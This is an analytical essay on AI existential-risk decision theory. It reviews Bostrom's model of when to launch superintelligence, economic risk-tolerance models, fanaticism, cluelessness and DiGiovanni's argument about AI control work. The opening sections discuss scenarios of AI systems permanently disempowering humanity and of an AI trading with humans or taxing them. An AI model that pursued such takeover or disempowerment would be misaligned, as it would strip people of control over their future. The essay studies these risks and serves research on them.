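*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a future in which AIs permanently disempower humanity is likely and could be comfortable. People mistreat farm animals to get something from them, but a superintelligence would need nothing from humans and so would have no reason to mistreat them. It could give them the best medicine and technology using little extra matter and energy, the only things that would be scarce. This would take only about as much goodwill as people might feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save with almost no effort. The essay still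 describes this future as a great loss, because humanity's descendants could never grow as capable as the AIs and would run out of energy sooner once the stars had died.

Readers of the essay doubted that an AI would value people just enough to keep them alive. If it valued them slightly less, it would let them die out, and if it valued them slightly more, it might share power with them. One reader compared leaving Earth some sunlight to a billionaire giving a couple of dollars to every stranger who asks, which billionaires could easily afford but don't do. The author also conceded that a sufficiently stingy AI might let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and old records, which would preserve humanity's future without saving anybody alive today.

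Self-interest might restrain an AI that had no goodwill. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that wants people's zinc to make paperclips. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, taking all their zinc would drive them away. Even if they can't leave, a patient AI does better by taking only part of what they produce, as a sensible autocrat taxes his subjects without ruining them. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity might still pay for goods in advance, because it can't steal what nobody has made yet. Thompson concludes that people do worst only if the AI is short-sighted and they can neither punish it nor leave.

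Thompson's argument works only as long as people can supply something more cheaply than the AI's own machines can. Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Thompson's argument is therefore more reassuring about the early years of a takeover, when the AI might still need human miners, than about the centuries that follow.

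### Bostrom's risky operation

If nobody builds superintelligence, nearly everyone alive today will still die within a century. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which a patient might sensibly choose because the disease will otherwise be fatal. He remarked in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives some reason to favour speed, since only people who live long enough can benefit from new technology. The 2026 paper calculates how much risk this reason could justify, leaving aside future generations and more exotic considerations.

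His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

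(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version also allows life to get better. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. A constant yearly risk m gives an average of 1/m years, so launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. This gives

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The threshold is high because the gain in years is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good.

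Survivors of a failed launch make surprisingly little difference. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of humanity would live out another 40 years after a failure. The average person would then get 20 years from a failure instead of none, and launching would be better when

(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × 20 > 40, or x < 98.6%.

Halving the death toll thus raises the threshold by less than two percentage points. If the gain were only 20 years, halving the death toll would raise the threshold from 33% to 50%, so Greenblatt's estimates matter much more to someone who expects modest medical progress.

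Fates worse than death matter even more. Several of Bostrom's readers complained that his model left out such fates, and one thought that a powerful few might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If a failure were as bad for people as 1,400 good years would be good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

### How long should people wait?

A patient might also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. If r is the continuous rate of that fall, launching after t years gives an average person

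E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years of life. The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is greatest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower than that. Until then, another year of research does more for a person's chances than the year's risk of dying takes away. The table applies the formula to several cases.

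| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 8.8 years | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 21 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 4.8 years |

Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of killing everyone. If research lowers that risk very slowly, people shouldn't wait, because waiting would gain them too little. If research lowers it very quickly, they shouldn't wait long, because the risk will soon be low. If research cuts the risk by 5% a year, they would launch after about nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting that long would give them a life expectancy of about 774 years, compared with 700 if they launched at once.

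These results change substantially if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years of life now, and the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. The potential gain is less than twice what they are risking, rather than 35 times as much. Discounting lowers the threshold for launching now instead of never from 97% to 44% and lengthens the nine-year wait to 15 years.

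By contrast, the prospect of a better life after the launch shortens the wait. If life becomes twice as good, the wait falls from 15 years to less than six. But this effect has a limit, because even people who hope for paradise want a good chance of reaching it. With the same discount rate and the same 5% progress, no improvement in life could justify launching immediately at a risk above about 52%.

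People may also value the next ten years more than ten extra years at the end of a very long life. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this with a curve from studies of how patients value extra years. He finds that this adjustment lengthens the best delays but doesn't change the general pattern.

A more serious problem is the model's assumption that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. The current rate is about 0.8% of the world's population, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. The rates differ because the model spreads people's deaths evenly over time, while in reality most people die when they are old. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short wait than in the model. Using 0.8% in the formula for p* lengthens the nine-year wait to about 27 years. The right answer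 is somewhere in between, since today's population will have a higher death rate as it ages.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The timing of the delay also matters. Before AGI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. After engineers build it but before they release it widely, researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. Bostrom expects very fast safety progress at this stage for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

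Suppose the risk is 50%, and a year of research cuts it by a twentieth before AGI exists but by half just afterwards. The earlier year lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points and the later one by 25, while the same number of people die from old age and disease during either year. Bostrom therefore advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, people do better by reaching AGI sooner, because the productive pause can then start earlier.

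He also considers safety tests, which let people launch early if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. The tests he imagines are crude. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails one test in five, so people learn little from a single pass. Even so, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two of AGI, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

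Progress against ageing would make a long delay less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, fewer of them might die during a 50-year wait than would die during a ten-year wait now. Some of Bostrom's critics thought he should have estimated the chance of such progress without superintelligence, since the lack of it was his main reason for haste. He agreed that better longevity medicine would favour waiting, but noted that progress had so far been slow.

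The advice to go fast and then stop assumes that somebody can stop, and the model's case for going fast is much weaker if nobody can. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, but he says such leads now last only a few months. A government ban might drive research into the military or abroad, and a strict global ban might never end. Hurrying towards AGI could also use up the goodwill between rivals that a later pause would require.

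### Why some economists accept far less risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question about wealth. They imagine a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3% a year and can either keep the economy growing at 1.75% a year or hand it over to an AI. If the AI is aligned, growth rises to perhaps 30% a year, and if it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately.

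The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If θ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and welfare has a ceiling however rich people become. The planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic.

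The ceiling explains most of this difference. Their results imply that people today already have about 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare when θ is 1.5. Ordinary growth would give them 99.64% on average over the discounted future, and AI-driven growth 99.92%. The planner won't accept more than a 0.28% chance of losing everything for such a small gain.

But people are this close to the ceiling only because the calculation puts present consumption at about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which implies that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. The table shows the limits if present consumption is instead 100 times subsistence, in which case the same person would need $470 a year to survive.

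| θ | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit at 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

The revised limits are still far below 97%, mainly because the benefit in Growiec and Prettner's model is greater wealth, while the benefit in Bostrom's is a life 35 times as long. A tenth car adds little to a good life, but another healthy decade might add as much as the one before. Growiec and Prettner's planner also counts everyone who would be born later, so extinction is a greater loss to the planner than to the people alive at the time.

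The economist Charles Jones had found the same divide in 2024. In Thompson's summary, Jones's model favours risky, explosive growth only if θ is close to 1 or if people expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal. Jones wrote that once consumption has sharply diminishing returns, "life becomes increasingly valuable". People are then less willing to risk their lives for wealth, but more willing to risk them for extra years of life. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would favour taking the risk, but they doubt that AI would reduce other dangers by nearly as much as the danger it adds.

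None of these models makes safety research look like a waste of money. In Bostrom's simplest model, each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, even with θ at 1, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, though at 30% growth the economy would make up the difference in about seven years. Jones estimated in 2025 that averting catastrophic risk from AI would be worth at least 1% of GDP a year. For the United States that is about $270 billion, whereas the world spent about $50 million on the problem in 2020.

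Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future. MacAskill and Trammell use similar reasoning in their trillion-dollar estimate of what Americans would pay for a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. Thornley and Shulman think voters could accept a policy based on this kind of analysis, but would reject one that demanded extreme sacrifices for people millions of years from now.

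### Whose risk is it to take?

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, which a surgeon needs even for an operation that would probably lengthen the patient's life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that they would. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question mad and refuse even 1%.

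That is a guess about public opinion, and people might answer differently if they were dying. But it points to a gap in the model, which measures how long and how well people live and includes little about what they want. Many want their country, their language or their religion to outlast them. Others would find a world of 1,000-year-olds repellent.

Bostrom writes in his paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a forum discussion, he added that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament" where several views share influence. He also argued that governments already act more as if their job were to benefit current citizens than everyone who might ever live. Haggstrom thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom publish reckless advice without having to defend it. The disclaimers also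 don't address the objection about consent, because even people who care only about themselves might object to others gambling with their lives.

Bostrom notes that old people may want to delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry it for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out, but this holds only for relatives who are already alive. Someone who also hopes for great-grandchildren loses more if everyone dies, and his model does not count that extra loss.

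Even a little concern for future people can change the result considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that willingness lengthens the best delay from about nine years to about 22 and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. On the impersonal view, much longer delays could be worthwhile.

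Another reader pointed out that the simplest model can't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, even though it would leave some people alive to carry on. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance, and that people who care about equality might object to the plan's very unequal results.

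The average also hides large differences between people. Suppose, in the same case, that one person has eight years to live and another has 60. By Bostrom's formula, the best option for the first is to launch now, at a 50% risk of death, and the best option for the second is to wait about 15 years. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from speed and the least to lose, so a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

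But this assumes that the worst off would get the treatment. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest lived as long as they would have anyway, the threshold for launching now would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in 100 did, it would fall to 25%, and the other 99 would be risking their lives with no chance of a longer one.

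## How should one choose when the stakes are vast and the odds unknown?

If future people count as much as present ones, their sheer number can settle almost any decision. Bostrom gave an example in 2013. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, 10¹⁶ people are still to come. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk of extinction by that much saves

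10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

in expectation, or 100 million. A donor who accepts this multiplication should prefer a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction to the certainty of saving 99 million people. With the 10³² people who might live at one time in the reachable galaxies, the same tiny reduction is worth at least 10²⁴ lives.

Philosophers use *fanaticism* to mean giving up a certain good for a minuscule chance of an enormous one. Bostrom himself made fun of it in his 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an astronomical number of happy days. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger only has to offer more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth. Critics suspect that appeals to the cosmic endowment work much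 the same way.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that fanaticism is harder to avoid than it seems. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks worth making because it multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only a thousandth less likely to work. After 693 trades, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

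Beckstead and Thomas think all three possible responses are unattractive. Someone who makes every trade is *reckless*, because they give up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. Someone who refuses a trade is *timid* if no prize, however large, would make up for the slightly lower odds. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means that a chain of improvements can end in something that is not better than its starting point.

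Maximizing expected value leads to reckless gambles unless value has an upper limit. Diminishing returns alone don't prevent this. Suppose a devil repeatedly offers someone a lifespan ten times longer, and each trade reduces their chance of living at all by a thousandth of its current value. If every tenfold increase in lifespan adds the same amount of value, that person would stop after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of living at all. But the devil could tempt them to continue by making the prizes grow faster.

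Another option is to ignore outcomes below some probability threshold, say one in a billion. But the answer then depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and nobody should ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the very best and very worst results of a gamble, except to break ties, but the revised rule is still timid.

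A raffle for saving lives illustrates a drawback of timidity. The original raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving only 999, which is clearly better. The next version raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original, although every step seemed to offer a large gain for the loss of at most one life.

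A limit on value also makes present choices depend on distant events. If enough wonderful things had already happened in remote galaxies, the universe might be so close to the limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives are worse. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain, or give the money to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research donation has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against the research, but he notes that people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors, for instance, are as ready to convict on fingerprint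 evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

His main arguments don't assume that people should maximise expected value. Someone who would rather save one life for certain than have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives might still prefer that gamble to curing one headache. But if we multiply all the stakes until the headache is as bad as a death, their preference has to reverse, even though the choice has the same structure. If they would rather cure the headache too, and would choose any certain benefit, however slight, over the gamble, they have a different problem. Somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

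Wilkinson also adapts an objection from population ethics. If we reject fanaticism, whether a gamble is worth taking today may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. His later paper *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against two critics.

These arguments make fanaticism hard to reject, but it is still an uncomfortable guide. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite benefit. A consistent fanatic might therefore not work on AI at all, because even twenty billion galaxies are a finite prize. The fanatic would do better to spend the money on positronium, or on whichever religion seemed most likely to offer eternal bliss.

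### A large risk and a small contribution

MacAskill's figure of 0.8 for Surviving implies a 20% chance of catastrophe this century, so concern about AI doesn't have to rest on tiny probabilities. Few people would call it fanatical to take precautions against a danger that likely. But no donor can remove the whole 20%. A decision should depend on how much one person or one grant would change the risk, which may be very little.

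The size of this effect is extremely uncertain. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers $1 million spent on preventing existential catastrophe. It would pay for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. If all that work could make survival one percentage point more likely, the $1 million would raise the probability of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Another estimate he cites, that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, implies at least 10⁻⁷ per million dollars, or five million times as much.

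For comparison, Tarsney estimates that $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements saves about 333 lives. The table shows how many lives would have to be at stake for the grant to do as much good.

| Extra chance of survival from $1 million | Basis | Lives at stake needed to match 333 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | $100 billion cuts the risk by one point | 3.3 billion |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | A high estimate for biosecurity | 420 billion |
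| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | A share of all human work | 17 quadrillion |

On the first estimate, the people alive today are enough to justify the grant. On the last estimate, even the 10¹⁶ people in Bostrom's example are not quite enough, so the case for the grant depends on humanity settling space or creating digital minds.

A small individual effect doesn't make a project a Pascal's mugging. If each of 100,000 grants makes survival 10⁻⁷ more likely, together they add one percentage point. If donors ignored any chance below one in a million, each would refuse, although a government following the same rule would fund the whole programme. The grants differ from Pascal's case because they add up to something likely to matter, whereas paying 100,000 muggers probably achieves nothing. The low estimates are more troubling because, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per million dollars, it would take $500 billion to add one chance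 in 100 million.

### Will the difference last?

Tarsney mainly asks whether we can predict an intervention's effects far enough ahead for the size of the future to matter. He models projects that try to put the world into a good state and keep it there, such as a state in which civilisation exists. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains, later events can cancel the difference such a project makes. A civilisation saved from a pandemic might die in a war 1,000 years later, or another civilisation might have arisen even if the pandemic had killed everyone.

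Let p be the added probability of reaching the good state, v the value of each year in it, and r the yearly rate of nullifying events. If v is constant, the expected gain is p × v/r. Suppose ten billion people live on Earth and each year of good life counts as one unit, so v is ten billion. Tarsney values the vitamin supplements at about 10,000 units, counting 30 years per life saved. The grant has a higher expected value than the supplements only if nullifying events come less than once in 50 million years when p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or less than once a decade when p is 10⁻⁷.

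Space settlement makes the condition much easier to meet. Tarsney finds that if civilisation spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the grant does better even with his low value of p, as long as r is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% a century. The constant risk of 20% a century in Thorstad's example is well above this limit.

But nobody knows r, and the calculation gives enormous weight to the chance that it is very small. When value grows with the cube of time, the expected gain is proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate 100 times lower makes the gain 100 million times larger. Even if someone gives that lower rate only a one-in-a-million chance, it contributes 100 times as much to the expected gain as the rate they actually believe in. Tarsney therefore concludes that the long-term project looks very good to anyone willing to rely on such small probabilities, but that on some plausible views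 of the world its advantage depends almost entirely on them.

### Two kinds of cluelessness

The projects discussed so far have effects that are uncertain in size but not in direction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what happens when people can't tell whether an action does more good than harm. She thinks this uncertainty is often harmless. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but leaving her on the kerb might too, for exactly parallel reasons, so we can treat the two possibilities as equally likely and ignore them.

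Her harder cases involve good reasons on each side. Bed nets save children from malaria, and the children who survive change the size of later populations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These later effects could easily outweigh the lives saved, and because the arguments are of quite different kinds, we have no justification for assuming that they cancel out. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

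Such cases are common in AI safety. Better methods of training models to follow instructions might prevent a takeover, but they might also make AI profitable sooner and intensify the race. A pause might give researchers time or let a less careful developer catch up. A rule such as Maxipok doesn't help someone who can't tell which action lowers the risk.

### An effect between −1 and +2 points

Some people think one should settle on a best guess and act on it. Others think that rational people can have *imprecise probabilities*, a range of probabilities that the evidence doesn't allow them to narrow down. The difference matters when the range includes both good and bad results, as with a hypothetical research programme whose expected effect on humanity's chance of survival is between −1 and +2 percentage points, depending on which reasonable reading of the evidence one uses.

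People who assign precise probabilities can each reach a decision, even if they disagree. Someone who treats every figure in the range as equally likely would expect an effect of +0.5 points, which is an excellent reason to fund the programme. A more pessimistic person who gives the bottom of the range a 70% chance and the top a 30% chance would expect −0.1 points and refuse.

When probabilities are imprecise, the usual rule is that one option is better than another only if it is better on every reasonable estimate of them. By that rule, the programme is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor exactly as good. Under a more cautious rule, which compares options only by their worst estimates, doing nothing is better because the programme could lower the chance of survival by a percentage point.

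Being unable to compare two options is different from thinking them equally good. If they were equally good, the slightest improvement to one would make it better. But if the programme came with a guaranteed extra 0.1 points of survival, its effect would range from −0.9 to +2.1 points, and it would still not count as better than doing nothing. A second project that is certain to add 0.1 points is better than doing nothing on every reading, yet there is no reason to choose it over the first programme, whose effect might be 20 times as large.

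An old objection to this is that someone who can't compare the programme with inaction might swap the improved programme for inaction, then inaction for the original programme, and end up with something plainly worse than they started with. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing the second swap, but then their choices depend on the past as well as on what is still available.

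### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people face a more basic problem than a wide range of probabilities, which he calls *unawareness*. He thinks they don't have the list of outcomes they need to work out an expected value. Some important possibilities have never occurred to anyone. Others, such as "misaligned AI takes over", cover so many different futures that nobody can say what they are worth.

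DiGiovanni argues that the possibilities people notice aren't a fair sample, so what they have overlooked may not be as likely to favour an action as to count against it. Those who want to act may think more readily of reasons for acting, and a small community may keep rediscovering its favourite ideas. Suppose campaigners for the welfare of digital minds realise that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. That discovery should also change their view of what else they may have missed, but there is no obvious way to work out by how much.

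DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to AI control, the attempt to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that work on control could change the chance of a permanent takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The numbers are invented, since his point is that nobody has grounds for more exact ones. In one of his cases, the work makes a takeover two points less likely, lasting rule by benevolent humans one point more likely, lasting rule by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and everything else 0.9 points more likely. If those four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the effect is

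−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes, the effect is −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence allows both values, so he concludes that an impartial altruist has no reason either to do the work or not to do it.

Most people who work on alignment would reply that a future run by benevolent people is very unlikely to be worth less than one run by a rogue AI. Under DiGiovanni's rule, that low probability doesn't matter, because a single reasonable reading on which the work does harm blocks the comparison, however many readings point the other way. A lot therefore depends on which readings are reasonable. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that, on any reasonable view, work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire.

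Another objection is that the argument would also undermine ordinary decisions, since people never know all of their consequences either. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that in everyday life people understand the main mechanisms and have a record of success, whereas altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions about the far future. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that he concludes "we" can't compare any two actions but doesn't specify who "we" are, and it isn't clear how much someone would have to know before they could rely on their best guess again.

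Even if DiGiovanni is right, he hasn't given a reason to do nothing, since inaction has consequences that are just as hard to foresee. He says other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. His argument also applies less to the person-affecting view. Someone who wants to save the people alive today still has to predict the next few decades, but doesn't have to compare civilisations that might exist in a billion years.

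### Four rules for acting anyway

The simplest rule is to maximise expected value using one's best guesses. It always gives an answer, and it forces people to state their assumptions. One defence of the rule, which DiGiovanni lists, is that a best guess only has to be slightly better than chance to be worth following. He replies that people have no direct evidence that their guesses about the very long run are even that good. The rule also doesn't show how fragile its answers are. In the earlier example, the programme goes from well worth funding to harmful if the chance of the bad reading rises above two thirds, and two sensible people could easily disagree about whether it is above or below that.

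*Robust satisficing* comes from planners who deal with deep uncertainty in fields such as water supply. They look for a policy that does well enough in as many plausible scenarios as possible, rather than the policy that does best in the most likely one. Suppose policy A scores 100, 90 and −50 in three scenarios, and policy B scores 40, 35 and 30. If the threshold for "well enough" is 25, they choose B, which passes in all three scenarios while A passes in two. If the threshold is 50, they choose A, which still passes in two while B passes in none. The choice of policy therefore depends on where planners set the threshold and which scenarios they include.

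The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad discuss two deeper challenges to the rule. The rule may appeal to people only because they tacitly assume that a policy that works in more scenarios is more likely to work, which brings back the probabilities the rule was supposed to avoid. It is also unclear why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could give weight to robustness and still look for the best policy overall.

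Another approach is to keep options open until people know more. Forethought suggests agreeing on limits to computing power so that AGI arrives later, and temporarily banning anyone from claiming resources in space. As an illustration, suppose humanity has to choose between two constitutions for the galaxies. One is worth 1 and the other 0.2, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now is worth 0.6 on average. If a century of study would give people an 80% chance of choosing correctly, waiting is worth

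0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

Waiting is then better unless it brings more than about a 29% risk of losing everything in the meantime. But the value of waiting depends on who eventually makes the choice. If a dictator takes over during the century and chooses at random, waiting has gained nothing. Even a donor who saves money for later can do harm, for instance by leaving an urgent project unfunded.

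MacAskill would like to first reach a society he calls *viatopia*, from the Latin word for "road". Its people would face little risk of catastrophe, share power widely, keep many futures possible and argue seriously about which to choose. It isn't a utopia, and they needn't already know what the best future looks like. This description makes the wish for open options more specific, because it describes the people who should hold them. However, the parts of viatopia can conflict. Thousands of independent communities, each with its own superintelligence, would keep many futures open, but any community might build a weapon that closed off all of them. A strong central authority could prevent that, but it would concentrate power. Viatopia includes both safety and shared power, but the concept doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

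### Weighing moral views against each other

All these rules need some account of what is good, and many people are unsure of that too. They could treat moral views like uncertain facts, multiplying an action's value on each view by the probability of that view and adding up the results. This is more natural than acting only on the view they find most plausible, which would ignore a view they thought 49% likely if they thought another was 51% likely.

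Combining moral views is hard because they have no common unit. Suppose someone gives a 70% probability to the person-affecting view and 30% to the impersonal view. If they use lives as the unit for both, the impersonal view will decide nearly every question, because it includes at least 10¹⁶ lives and the person-affecting view includes eight billion. It would dominate even at a probability of 0.1%. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that anyone who combines moral views by expected utility, and gives any weight to a reckless one, ends up reckless too.

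To prevent this, one can rescale each view so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. In the final column of the illustration below, the impersonal view has a weight of 0.3 and the person-affecting view has a weight of 0.7.

| Policy | Impersonal view | Person-affecting view | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for decades | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Launch as soon as possible | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
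| Wait a few years | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The compromise wins because it does fairly well on both views. But the scale depends on which options are on the list, so adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose someone adds one that scores −9 on the impersonal view and 0 on the other. After rescaling, the impersonal scores for the three original policies become 1, 0.9 and 0.98. An early launch now wins with a total of 0.97, compared with about 0.85 for waiting a few years.

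Researchers can make the scale less sensitive to such additions, for example by giving each view's scores the same spread instead of matching the views' best and worst options. But any such method gives the views roughly equal influence by design, and someone might reasonably think that more is at stake if the impersonal view is true. The moral parliament Bostrom has in mind avoids a common unit by letting the views bargain, with more seats for the more plausible ones, but it needs voting rules that are just as hard to justify.

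### Four projects compared

The choice of rule can change which projects rank highest. As a last illustration, suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, a future without catastrophe 10 (MacAskill's upper estimate), extinction or takeover 0, and a hell −100. Suppose also that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. Each project below is a large programme, and the best guess for each is the middle of its range. A negative number in a range means that the project backfires.

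The first column of results uses expected value on the impersonal view. The robust satisficing column gives the share of each range in which the project does no harm. On the person-affecting view, success gives everyone alive 1,400 more years (as in Bostrom's model), takeover kills everyone, and a hell is as bad as those years are good. The last column counts suffering 100 times as much as happiness. The pause lasts two years, and 0.8% of people die each year. Limits on power also lower the chance of a hell by 0.001 percentage points and make people alive today 0.2 points more likely to receive the longer lives.

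| Project | Best guess and range, in percentage points | Expected value | Robust satisficing | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment work | Takeover risk down 0.5 (−1 to 2) | 3rd (0.05) | 3rd (67%) | 1st (7 years) | 4th (0.05) |
| A two-year pause | Takeover risk down 1 (−3 to 5) | 1st (0.10) | 4th (63%) | 4th (−4 years) | 3rd (0.10) |
| Limits on concentrated power | Flourishing up 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 2nd (0.08) | 2nd (75%) | 2nd (3 years) | 2nd (0.18) |
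| S-risk work | Risk of a hell down 0.004 (−0.001 to 0.009) | 4th (0.004) | 1st (90%) | 3rd (0.1 years) | 1st (0.40) |

By DiGiovanni's rule, none of the four projects is better than doing nothing, because every range includes some harm.

The most stable results concern s-risk work. It ranks last on expected value unless its effect is more than 12 times as large as assumed, and first on the suffering-focused view for anyone who counts suffering at least 27 times as much as happiness. Its first place under robust satisficing is much less secure, because it depends on treating a project as good enough if it does no harm. If a project had to gain at least 0.05 instead, s-risk work would never qualify and would drop to last.

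Limits on concentrated power do reasonably well in every column, which makes them attractive to someone who can't decide between the rules. Their rank by expected value still depends on how good the future would be without them. If a future without catastrophe were worth 50 instead of 10, the expected value of alignment work and the pause would be five times as high, and limits on power would fall to third.

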